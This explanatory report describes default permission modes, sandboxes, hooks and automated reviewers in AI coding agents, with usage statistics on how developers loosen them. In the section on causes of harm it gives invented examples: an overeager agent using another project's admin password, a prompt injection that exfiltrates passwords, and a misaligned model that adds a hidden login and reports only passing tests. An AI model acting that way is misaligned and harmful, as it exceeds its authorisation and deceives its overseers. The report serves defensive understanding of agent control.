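# Default permissions for AI coding agents on production codebases, and the layers of control around them

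## What is a coding agent, and what can it reach?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and running tools until it has finished a programming task. These are ordinary tools for reading and editing files, searching a project, and running commands in the shell (the text interface developers use to operate a computer). *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) dates the current products to 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code that February and OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, while GitHub Copilot, Gemini and Cursor gained agents between February and June. Older coding assistants suggested the next few lines in the file open on the screen. An agent searches the whole project, changes several files, runs the program to see whether the change worked, and tries again if it didn't.

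The model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, applies the user's settings and carries out its actions. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it works on. A production codebase is code that an organisation deploys to real users. Production systems are the live servers and databases on which that code runs. The two are separate, but an agent can sometimes get from the code to the live systems in a few steps.

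### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" as its worked example. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the conversation so far, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how OpenAI's agent works. A tool call is a short structured request containing a tool's name and inputs. In this example, the model returns a call to the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, but nothing has run on the computer yet.

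Next the harness checks the call against its settings. It may run the command, refuse it, or stop and ask the developer. If the call passes, the harness hands the command to the operating system, which starts a new process and makes its own checks, most importantly whether this user account may open the files involved. The tests run, and three fail. The harness adds that output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

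The model now issues calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file. In the next round it issues calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests, and this time all three pass. It then produces a message with no tool call, and the loop ends. A bigger job can take dozens of calls, and possibly hundreds, according to Bolin.

The loop continues after a refusal. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries something else or reports that it cannot go on. The alternative is often safer, but the agent may still reach the same outcome with a different command.

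The harness checks the text of a command, but the operating system runs everything the command triggers. If the harness allows `npm test`, the operating system runs whatever the project's test script contains, including any code the agent edited a minute earlier.

### Why the agent holds the developer's keys

An operating system limits what a program may do largely according to the user account it runs under. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the harness and every command it launches run under the developer's account. The operating system therefore treats a deletion the model chose the same way as one the developer typed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's reach as "Any command you could run". Even where Claude Code asks before it touches files outside the project, Anthropic warns that an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account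 can".

Keys and passwords can reach an agent in the same way. Many developers keep them in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. Some organisations use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and put their Amazon Web Services keys into Claude Code's settings to do so. According to *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, from the security company Imperva, those keys may then pass to every shell command and other program that Claude Code starts. If the keys carry broad rights, those programs could have access to the organisation's entire Amazon account.

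Codex narrows this somewhat. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's guide from April, describes a built-in filter that removes environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. A tool that needs one of them then fails with an authentication error and no indication of the reason. The filter also doesn't protect logins stored in files, where cloud providers' command-line programs usually keep them.

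All of this comes from where the process runs, and would be true of any program a developer started the same way. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states, "Access and credentials apply where the tools run." When Anthropic hosts a session on its own servers, for example, the agent works in a separate virtual machine that holds a short-lived credential for that one session. The developer's GitHub credential never enters the machine.

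### From the codebase to production systems

Someone who maintains a live service usually needs to deploy it, read its logs and inspect its database, so the tools and logins for this are often on the same laptop as the code. The tools may include `kubectl`, which controls applications on a cluster of servers, or `terraform`, which creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. An agent on that laptop can run the same programs with the same logins. It could also change production by accident. If a project's settings file holds the address of the production database and the agent runs a test that clears the database's tables, the test will erase production data.

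An agent can also change production without a production password. Many teams have a pipeline that automatically builds and releases whatever lands on the repository's main branch, so an agent that can push code to that branch can in effect change the live service. Microsoft advises developers to check what an external action will do as well as where it goes, because access to a permitted service can include writes and deployments.

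An agent's actions on live systems are also harder to undo than its edits to code. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. Anthropic cautions that these checkpoints don't cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments, and some teams have already suffered losses from such actions.

### The controls around the loop

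The harness's check depends heavily on the *permission mode*, the setting that determines which actions can run without anyone's approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode pauses for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A *bypass mode*, which other vendors call full access, run everything or allow all, skips nearly all of these pauses. The default mode varies by product.

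When the harness does stop, it shows an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. For the test command above, Claude Code displays the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and a short list of answers. One answer allows the command and stops Claude Code from asking again about commands that begin with `npm test`. Choosing it creates a *permission rule*, a written pattern for a kind of action that the harness should allow, ask about or deny. Claude Code applies deny rules before ask rules, and ask rules before allow rules. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every command that starts with `aws` also blocks a harmless listing command, even if a narrower rule allows it.

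An *automated reviewer* is a second model that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In OpenAI's Codex, most commands run inside a sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges only the ones that would go beyond it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

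A *hook* is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command, and it can block the action. It involves no judgement unless someone builds that in. Anthropic gives an example that blocks edits to `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords.

A *sandbox* limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach while it runs. The operating system or a container (a sealed-off environment with its own files) enforces the limits. Programs that the command starts inherit them, so if the agent runs a script that launches `terraform`, the limits apply to `terraform` too. A sandbox can restrict some kinds of access more than others. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a default that let commands write only within the project directory but read from nearly the whole computer.

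A *context file* is a text file of instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the model reads at the start of a session. Galster and colleagues compare these files to READMEs for agents, with contents such as build commands and coding conventions. A context file affects only the model. If a team writes "never touch the production database" in one, the model is less likely to try, but the instruction doesn't change what the harness will carry out. Both Anthropic and Microsoft warn users not to mistake such instructions for enforcement.

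An *MCP server* is a program that gives the agent extra tools, such as one that queries a database or operates a browser, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Controls on the shell may not cover these tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Developers can change many of these settings themselves, but they cannot override *managed settings*, which their organisation imposes. An organisation can use these to forbid bypass mode on every machine, for instance.

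### Four causes of harm

Anthropic built its automated reviewer after keeping an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The examples below are invented, and each starts from the same request to fix a failing test.

- Overeager action: the agent understands the task but goes further than the user authorised. The test cannot log in to a database, so the agent finds an administrator's password in another project and uses it.
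- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It empties a database to get clean test data, taking it for a scratch copy when a whole department shares it.
- Prompt injection: text planted in something the agent reads redirects it. A comment in a downloaded library tells AI agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent sends them.
- Misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. It repairs the test, adds a hidden login to `auth.ts` for its own later use, and reports only that the tests pass.

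Anthropic wrote in the same article that it was not seeing misaligned models of this kind in practice at the time, though it tests each model it releases for the problem. It tuned the reviewer to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because those were what it had recorded. Overeager actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and reads like sensible problem-solving, even when it goes further than the user would have allowed. Trębacz and colleagues argue that one cause is the agent's job itself, since an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

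The cause of a harmful action matters a good deal when trying to prevent it. A clearer request may stop an overeager action but will do little against text planted by an attacker. The cause matters much less once the agent attempts the action. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown address, for example, does no harm if the harness blocks it or the agent never had the passwords.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

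Computer security had terms for both remedies long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for systems that several people share, and two of them apply directly to coding agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the rights their job requires. The main argument is that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when no one intends harm. An agent that inherits all the rights of a developer's account breaks this principle. Fixing a test in `auth.ts` requires access to the project's files and a way to run the tests, but not the right to delete a cloud database.

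*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, defend it by comparing what happens when a list of permitted actions or a list of forbidden ones has a gap. If a permitted action is missing from the first list, the system refuses something legitimate, somebody complains, and the owner fixes the list. A gap in the list of forbidden actions allows something the system should have blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

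One product can follow this principle in one place and depart from it in another. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval of any command that no rule covers, which is fail-safe. Its sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in May 2026, was not fail-safe by default. If the sandbox could not start, the harness showed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless someone had changed a setting to make it stop instead. An obvious reason for such a choice is that a tool that refuses to work on a badly configured machine will annoy its users. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for exceptions to their principles, but they treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble that calls for a careful review of the design.

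## What do the main tools allow by default?

The main tools have quite different default permission modes. As of late November 2026, Claude Code starts most sessions in a mode where a second model reviews risky actions, and Cursor recommends a similar mode as its default. Codex and VS Code still leave those decisions to the developer, though far fewer arise in Codex because most of its commands run in a sandbox. No tool covered here generally starts in a bypass mode by default, but one kind of VS Code session always runs in one.

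### Claude Code and Cursor: a second model reviews

Until August 2026, Claude Code started in Manual mode, which prompts the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer replaces most prompts. Enterprise customers and people who use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By November 24, according to Anthropic, version 2.1.283 and later started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider.

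In auto mode, the agent can read and edit files within the project without review. Shell commands that do more than read go to the reviewer, which works from a long written list of things to allow and block. By default it allows:

- installing packages that the project's own files already declare
- read-only web requests
- reading `.env` and sending a password from it to the service the password belongs to
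- pushing to any branch of the current repository, including the main one

Claude Code blocks production deployments and database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage, and force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. It also blocks commands that download a script and run it straight away. A developer can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action in the conversation. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

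Edits to the `.git` folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings go to the reviewer even when the files are inside the project. The first time the agent reads a file outside the project with its file tools, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it. One of the answers lets the agent make all such reads from then on without asking again.

Some sessions still start in Manual mode. Since version 2.1.302, these have included all non-interactive runs with no mode set, which a script starts with `claude -p` or through Anthropic's Agent SDK. Before that, some could start in auto mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt in these runs, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the calling program has approved it. Organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the US health-privacy law, also start in Manual, as do sessions on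 older models that auto mode doesn't support. Developers who had already chosen a starting mode keep it. A settings file in a repository can also change the starting mode for everyone who opens the repository in a terminal, but Claude Code ignores auto and bypass modes set there.

Cursor moved earlier, introducing Auto-review, its recommended default, in version 3.6 on May 29, 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Auto-review relies more on a sandbox than Claude Code's auto mode does. Cursor immediately runs any call on the user's allowlist of pre-approved actions. It runs other shell commands in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and sends the remaining calls to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks a call and the agent still judges it necessary, Cursor asks the developer.

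Cursor's sandbox lets commands write to the project and temporary folders, except for a few sensitive paths such as `.git/hooks`. It blocks network access except to a built-in list of domains. Most of these serve package managers and language tools, but the list also includes `github.com` and `google.com`. By default, the agent can read files outside the project without approval, including any stored cloud logins. Version 3.23, released on October 1, added a setting that makes Cursor ask first, but it is off by default.

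### Codex, VS Code and Android Studio: a person reviews

On a developer's own computer, Codex starts in a sandbox and asks when an action needs to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, commands by default have no network access and can write only to the workspace, which includes the project folder and temporary directories. The project's `.git` folder is in the workspace but is read-only. Codex can also read files outside the workspace. Web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages.

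In a folder without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because a bad edit there would be hard to undo. It may also start in this mode until the developer marks the folder as trusted.

This default seems to have held through the autumn. On September 3, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, showed the same sandbox, with the user as reviewer. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no new default mode in the weeks before Codex CLI reached version 0.170.0 on November 18.

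Trębacz and colleagues report an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The other 720, about one in fourteen, would have stopped for a person's approval in the default mode. The ratio depends on the project and its configuration, so a team that constantly calls outside services would probably see more prompts. Codex's automated reviewer can handle these requests instead, but the user has to select it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

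VS Code with GitHub Copilot relies more on approval prompts. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, as of November 18, new sessions start with Manual permissions. Common read-only commands run without confirmation, and VS Code asks before doing anything else that the user's settings don't already approve. Assisted permissions, the second level, uses a model to judge each call, and Allow all, the third, skips the prompts. The sandbox is a separate setting, still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

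Worktree sessions in VS Code's Agents window are a large exception because they always use Allow all. A worktree is a second working copy of a repository in its own folder, which lets an agent work without disturbing the files the developer has open. The agent's commands still run on the same computer under the same account, so with the sandbox off, the session is equivalent to an ordinary bypass mode. A developer might choose it simply to keep two pieces of work apart.

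VS Code can also host Claude and Codex sessions, which have their own permission modes, so teams that use VS Code can have different defaults.

According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the Gemini agent in Android Studio, the company's editor for Android apps, also asks permission for file access, shell commands, web access and MCP servers unless the developer has already approved the action. The developer can allow the action once or always.

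Google's other coding tool, Antigravity, has a sandbox for terminal commands. When the blogger DeepakNess quoted Google's documentation, the sandbox was off by default and worked only on macOS, though Google said the default might change. DeepakNess turned the sandbox on, found that it kept prompting for a command to change a folder's ownership, and turned it off again.

### Why cloud agents often don't ask

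A cloud agent works on a copy of the repository, on a temporary machine that the vendor provides. Cursor gives each of its Cloud Agents a dedicated machine, "so the agent never asks you to approve an action". The developer's personal files and logins aren't on that machine, and a mistaken deletion usually destroys only a copy. Approval prompts would also interrupt people who hand tasks to a cloud agent so that they can do something else.

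The vendor instead restricts what the machine can reach and what data can leave it. For example, Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes how GitHub's cloud agent runs in a sandbox on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and tests, with limits on which branches it can push to. A firewall restricts the agent's internet access by default because, GitHub says, the agent might otherwise leak code or other sensitive information. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a team configures.

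The agent delivers its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes. By default, GitHub has the agent check the code for security problems and get a review from Copilot's code review. The repository's automated workflows then wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub requires this approval because workflows can have access to secrets, and it warns that running them without approval may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository. Teams can turn this requirement off. If they leave it on, a person decides whether to run the workflows at the end of the task, when they can see the whole change.

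In Codex's cloud version, a setup script first runs with internet access and any secrets it needs, for example to download packages. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless someone enables internet access for that environment. Google also offers a hosted Antigravity agent, which runs in an isolated Linux sandbox, according to *Lingkungan di agen terkelola* (the Indonesian edition of Google's guide to agent environments).

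### The defaults side by side

The table covers fresh installations with no added rules. Dates are for 2026, and a dash means no information.

| Tool | Edits in the project | Shell commands | Network | Reads outside the project | Who reviews | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (November) | Unasked, except protected files | Read-only ones unasked; others reviewed | Read-only requests allowed; others reviewed | Asks at the first one | Second model; developer after repeated blocks | Transcripts on the developer's computer |
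| Cursor, Auto-review (November) | Unasked, except protected files | In the sandbox where possible; others reviewed | Built-in list of domains; others reviewed | Unasked | Second model; developer for some blocked calls | — |
| Codex, local (June to September) | Unasked, except protected folders | Unasked in the sandbox | Off; asks | Unasked | Developer | Export to monitoring systems off |
| VS Code with Copilot, Manual (November) | Asks unless settings approve | Read-only ones unasked; others ask | Asks unless settings approve | Asks unless settings approve | Developer | Debug logs |
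| VS Code with Copilot, worktree (November) | Unasked | Unasked | Unasked | Unasked | Nobody | Debug logs |
| Gemini in Android Studio | Asks until approved | Asks until approved | Asks until approved | Asks until approved | Developer | — |
| GitHub cloud agent (August) | Unasked | Unasked | Firewall with a list of allowed hosts | Developer's computer out of reach | A person, at the pull request | Blocked requests appear in the pull request |
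| Codex cloud (June to September) | Unasked | Unasked | Off after setup | Developer's computer out of reach | A person, afterwards | Work log |

Logging gets less attention in these defaults than permissions do. Codex can send a company's monitoring system a record of tool calls, their results and who approved them, but this export is off by default. Claude Code keeps session transcripts in the developer's home directory, so a security team may have to go to the developer's laptop to investigate an agent's odd behavior. GitHub's cloud agent does better in one respect, because when the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible.

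### One task under each default

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a date-handling package to a JavaScript project on GitHub, run the tests, and push the result to a new branch called `fix-dates`. The documented rules imply the following at each step.

**Installing the package.** Codex stops at `npm install` because the command has to download files and the network is off. Cursor's built-in list includes the npm registry, so the command can run in the sandbox without a prompt or review. In Claude Code, the command goes to the reviewer, which by default allows packages the project already declares. This one is new, so the reviewer has to check it against the developer's request. VS Code asks the developer for approval. GitHub's cloud agent can install the package if the firewall allows the registry. Codex cloud can't download it once the agent phase has begun, so the setup script would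 have to install it first.

Codex and Cursor run `npm test` in their sandboxes without asking. *How do permissions work in Codex?*, a forum answer, contrasts `npm test`, which runs without a prompt, with an `npm install` that needs extra access. Claude Code sends the test command to its reviewer. VS Code probably asks first, since running tests is not a read-only command, and offers to approve the same command for future runs.

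The tests may also run code from the package the agent has just installed. The sandboxes in Codex and Cursor confine that code too, but Claude Code's sandbox is separate from auto mode and may be off.

**Pushing the branch.** The agent must commit its changes before pushing them. Codex should need approval for both, because a commit writes to the read-only `.git` folder and a push uses the network. VS Code should also need approval for both. Cursor's built-in list includes `github.com`, so a push there may stay within the sandbox's limits and skip review, but a push to a company's own Git server would go to the reviewer. GitHub's cloud agent pushes to a branch it is allowed to use and leaves the pull request for a person.

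Claude Code's reviewer normally allows a push, including one to the main branch, after checking that the changes don't contain secrets or break another of its rules. Anthropic lists pushes to the default branch among the actions to allow and production deployments among those to block, so the two conflict for a team whose pipeline releases everything that lands on main. Any branch protection on the Git server still applies, and a team can restore the prompt with a rule that requires approval before `git push`.

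By this count, the developer answers about three prompts in Codex, four in VS Code's Manual mode, and possibly none in Claude Code or Cursor. Before August, Claude Code would have prompted the developer at every step.

### What "running on defaults" means now

In early 2026, developers who were tired of approval prompts often had no alternative but to turn the checks off. VS Code's March releases had three permission levels, Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, and the last two let the agent proceed without approvals (GitHub, 2026). Codex users had a similar choice between the default mode and full access until OpenAI released its automated reviewer in April. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts were a risk because they led people to choose full access, write very broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. Anthropic made much the same case for auto mode.

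At the same time, Cursor and OpenAI were phasing out their strictest settings. Cursor deprecated Ask Every Time in version 3.5 on May 22, a week before Auto-review arrived, though an empty allowlist has the same effect. Codex's `untrusted` approval policy allowed only known-safe read operations to run automatically. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had retired it by the end of August. Teams that relied on the policy to require human approval inside the sandbox now have to write rules for particular commands, such as `git commit`.

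When an agent runs on default settings, a second model may now approve most of its actions in place of a person, or a sandbox may limit them with no review. Any figure for how many teams keep the defaults should therefore include its date. A Claude Code user on the Pro plan who never opened the settings was approving most edits and commands by hand in July, but very few by September. The change came with a Claude Code update and didn't require the user to choose it, though a notice appeared the first time a session started in auto mode.

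Two colleagues on the same Enterprise plan can have different defaults, because version 2.1.282 starts in Manual mode and version 2.1.283 starts in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so a team on the new default has to arrange that review itself.

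## How many teams leave the defaults unchanged?

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that most teams run coding agents with default permissions, no hooks and no instructions. Hooks are rare in public repositories, but context files, which hold the instructions, are common where a team has visibly configured an agent. Many individual users have changed their permissions from the defaults, mostly to settings with fewer checks.

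None of the main sources counts teams directly. Researchers count public repositories, and vendors count users and sessions.

### What public repositories contain

The most detailed count comes from Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*. On March 16, 2026, they queried a database of GitHub projects for repositories with a licence, at least ten stars, two contributors and one pull request. Each also had to be at least 18 months old and have a commit from the past six months. The query excluded forks (copies of other projects) and returned 187,304 repositories.

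They then removed archived projects, tutorials and link collections, along with anything that lacked a recognised open-source licence or used a less common programming language. The largest cut, of 86,331 repositories, came from requiring at least 352 commits and six watchers. Removing duplicates left 40,585. They set aside 1,159 more, mostly because the README wasn't in English, and used the model GPT-5.2 to judge whether each of the rest was part of an engineered software project. Signs of such a project include a stated purpose, installation instructions and automated builds. This left 36,710 repositories.

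Galster and colleagues searched repositories for files that configure Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. They found at least one such file in 4,738 repositories, or 12.9% of those searched. Of the repositories with such a file, 4,463 (94%) had context files, 124 (2.6%) had MCP configurations and 101 (2.1%) had hooks.

Many of the other 87% of teams presumably don't use agents at all, so 87% is not the share running agents on defaults. The dataset can't separate the two groups because Galster and colleagues looked for agents' signatures on commits only in repositories that already had a configuration file.

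The 12.9% is also an undercount. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the shared repository. If that held for this sample, the true share would be about 16%. Some developers also store their agent configuration in a separate personal repository, where a search of the project won't find it.

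The sampling rules favour established projects with several contributors, which are probably closer to production codebases than the average GitHub repository is. But the rules exclude private code, and Galster and colleagues note that companies may use agents more there and under different constraints.

The number of configured repositories is rising. In an earlier study, Galster and colleagues found 2,853 of them in a snapshot from February 2026. The two studies filtered and classified projects differently, so comparing them shows the direction of change but not its speed. Part of the rise must come from more people using agents. Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

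### Hooks are rare

Galster and colleagues also broke the March figures down by tool. Percentages are shares of the repositories configured for that tool.

| Tool | Configured repositories | With a context file | With a settings file | With hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,525 | 2,413 (95.6%) | 415 (16.4%) | 95 (3.8%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,397 | 1,365 (97.7%) | 91 (6.5%) | 29 (2.1%) |
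| Cursor | 466 | 328 (70.4%) | 66 (14.2%) | 15 (3.2%) |
| Gemini | 183 | 178 (97.3%) | 71 (38.8%) | 8 (4.4%) |
| Codex | 53 | 49 (92.5%) | 24 (45.3%) | 4 (7.5%) |

The rows overlap because one repository can configure several tools, and each row counts the repository's files for all of them. The earlier study found no way to configure Codex hooks from a repository, so the four in the Codex row probably belong to another tool. The Codex percentages are also based on only 53 repositories.

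Hooks may be scarce even among heavy users. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Red Hat, analysed September 2026 scans of repositories with more elaborate agent configurations. The researchers found candidates through GitHub topics, README mentions, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. Repositories found this way tend to belong to people who advertise or distribute agent tooling.

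The Red Hat study started with 9,295 candidates. It excluded 3,065 with no agent configuration, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single type of component and fewer than five skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions for particular tasks. After some smaller exclusions, there remained 511 collections of skills and 2,660 "setups", which each had at least two types of component. The median setup had six components. Most of the configured repositories in Galster and colleagues' dataset contain only context files, so the Red Hat rules would have excluded them.

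Even so, only 533 of the 2,660 setups (20%) had any hook or settings component. Kapner and colleagues counted the two together, so the share with hooks is at most 20% and probably much lower.

Both studies miss hooks that developers keep in their personal settings or that organisations impose through managed settings. Some of the hooks they did find may also have nothing to do with safety, since a hook can simply reformat a file after each edit. The claim about hooks is well supported, at least for public repositories.

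### Instructions are common, but the denominator matters

The finding that 94% of configured repositories have context files is partly circular, because a context file alone is enough for a repository to count as configured, and most had no other qualifying configuration. The figure shows that teams that commit any agent configuration nearly always include instructions. It doesn't measure how many teams use agents without writing instructions.

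For the census in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Zarzycki selected projects by popularity, whether or not they used agents. On October 16, 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder, and 26.3% had one or both. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred repositories. By language, it ranged from 13% for C projects to 41% for TypeScript projects.

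Here too, an unknown number of the projects without instructions don't use agents. It would be more useful to count only repositories where people do use agents, and Zarzycki cites an estimate by Díaz and colleagues that 21.7% of those have an instruction file. That would leave nearly four in five without one, which supports the common claim. However, the estimate uses a different definition from the census, and any such count depends on detecting agent use from the traces agents leave, which are incomplete. According to Robbes and colleagues, more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use have none in their commits.

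So the claim about instructions is wrong for teams that have visibly configured an agent, but it may well be right for repositories that use agents as a whole.

Projects that have instructions usually have more than a stub. The median project in Zarzycki's census had 818 words of instructions, and about 98% of projects included at least one rule. 15.8% of the instruction sets show signs of coming from a command that generates a starter file, but people or agents had edited 82% of the sets after creating them.

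Instruction files are also weak evidence of whether a team has restricted its agent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites an earlier study that found security-related content in only 14.8% of instruction files. Yan took the security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one. Built-in controls could enforce only about 4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. Yan didn't check whether any of the projects had set up those controls.

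### Shared settings show little loosening

A team can commit a settings file that applies to everyone working on the project. Galster and colleagues found 472 such files, so at most one in ten configured repositories has one. These files can also cover things other than permissions, so shared permission rules are probably even rarer.

Kapner and colleagues examined what the shared rules allow and found a "broad execution grant" in 67 of their 2,660 setups (2.5%). This permission rule lets the agent run any shell command, or a program such as Python that can itself run almost anything, without an approval prompt. The share was 12.6% among the 533 setups with a hook or settings component, which is a fairer comparison because the others had nowhere to put such a rule. Skills can also pre-approve tools while they run, and 101 setups (3.8%) had skills that did so broadly. In total, 165 setups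 (6.2%) had one or both.

A more common problem was unpinned MCP packages, which appeared in 260 setups (9.8%), or about a quarter of those that configured an MCP server. These packages are listed without a version number, so the harness may later download and run a newer release even though nobody has changed the configuration. Leaving a package unpinned doesn't change the agent's permissions, but it lets an outside publisher change the code behind the agent's tools.

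Because the sample favours heavy users, these percentages don't apply to teams in general. Heavy users have more components, which gives them more chances to include a risky one, but they may also know the tools better. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure how many risky settings their scanner missed, or whether anyone's agent used the ones it found.

### Personal settings show a lot

Individual developers often loosen permissions in ways these studies can't detect. According to Anthropic, when a developer answers "don't ask again" to a shell prompt, Claude Code saves the resulting rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Developers normally keep this file out of the shared repository.

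Some publish it anyway. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from GitHub and counted the rules in them:

- 14.5% allowed any Python program
- 22.2% allowed any use of `rm`, the command that deletes files
- 19.7% allowed any `git push`
- 1.1% had a deny rule of any kind

These files aren't a fair sample of Claude Code users. A developer who has never saved a permission may not have the file, and people who publish private settings might be less careful in other ways. UpGuard also sells security products, and it overstated at least one risk by treating rules for the file-search command `find`, present in 29% of files, as permission to run any other command. Kapner and colleagues initially made the same assumption, then removed 62 findings after learning that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve the riskier uses of `find` under such a rule.

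Anthropic, which can count its users directly, reported that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It added that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for programs like Python or Node, which have much the same effect in practice. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, in which case nearly half had allowed the agent to run almost any shell command, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter had.

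Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is the weakest evidence of risk because it groups people who stopped the prompts for `npm test` with people who turned off nearly every check. A clearer sign is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, though this figure gives more weight to people who use Claude Code all day than to occasional users.

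An earlier analysis suggests that people loosen permissions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervised the agent, stepping in when something went wrong.

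Staff at OpenAI do the same. In the company's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority of users" who let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox, but they don't give a number. By the end of April, most of the token usage (the amount of text the model processes) in OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app came from sessions with the automated reviewer. Users had to select that reviewer, so most of this work no longer ran under the default permission mode.

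The vendors' figures don't separate weekend projects from production codebases, or show how many of the bypass sessions ran inside a container where the agent could do little damage. Anthropic published its June figures while arguing that auto mode should replace manual approval, so it had a reason to emphasise how many people were avoiding prompts. Still, the vendors' figures come from actual use, and UpGuard's count is broadly consistent with them.

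The June figures also predate August, when auto mode became the default. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, including those for Python and Node, and restores them if the user switches to another mode. Many of the broad rules from June may therefore have no effect now. The new default may have had less effect on the use of bypass mode, since developers who had already chosen a starting mode could keep it.

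By mid-2026, many Claude Code users had changed the default permissions, usually in ways that led to fewer prompts. At least for that tool, it was no longer true that most users kept the defaults.

### Nobody has counted companies

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of companies which permission modes their developers use, whether they have hooks, or what they impose through managed settings. The nearest substitute is *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of individual practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

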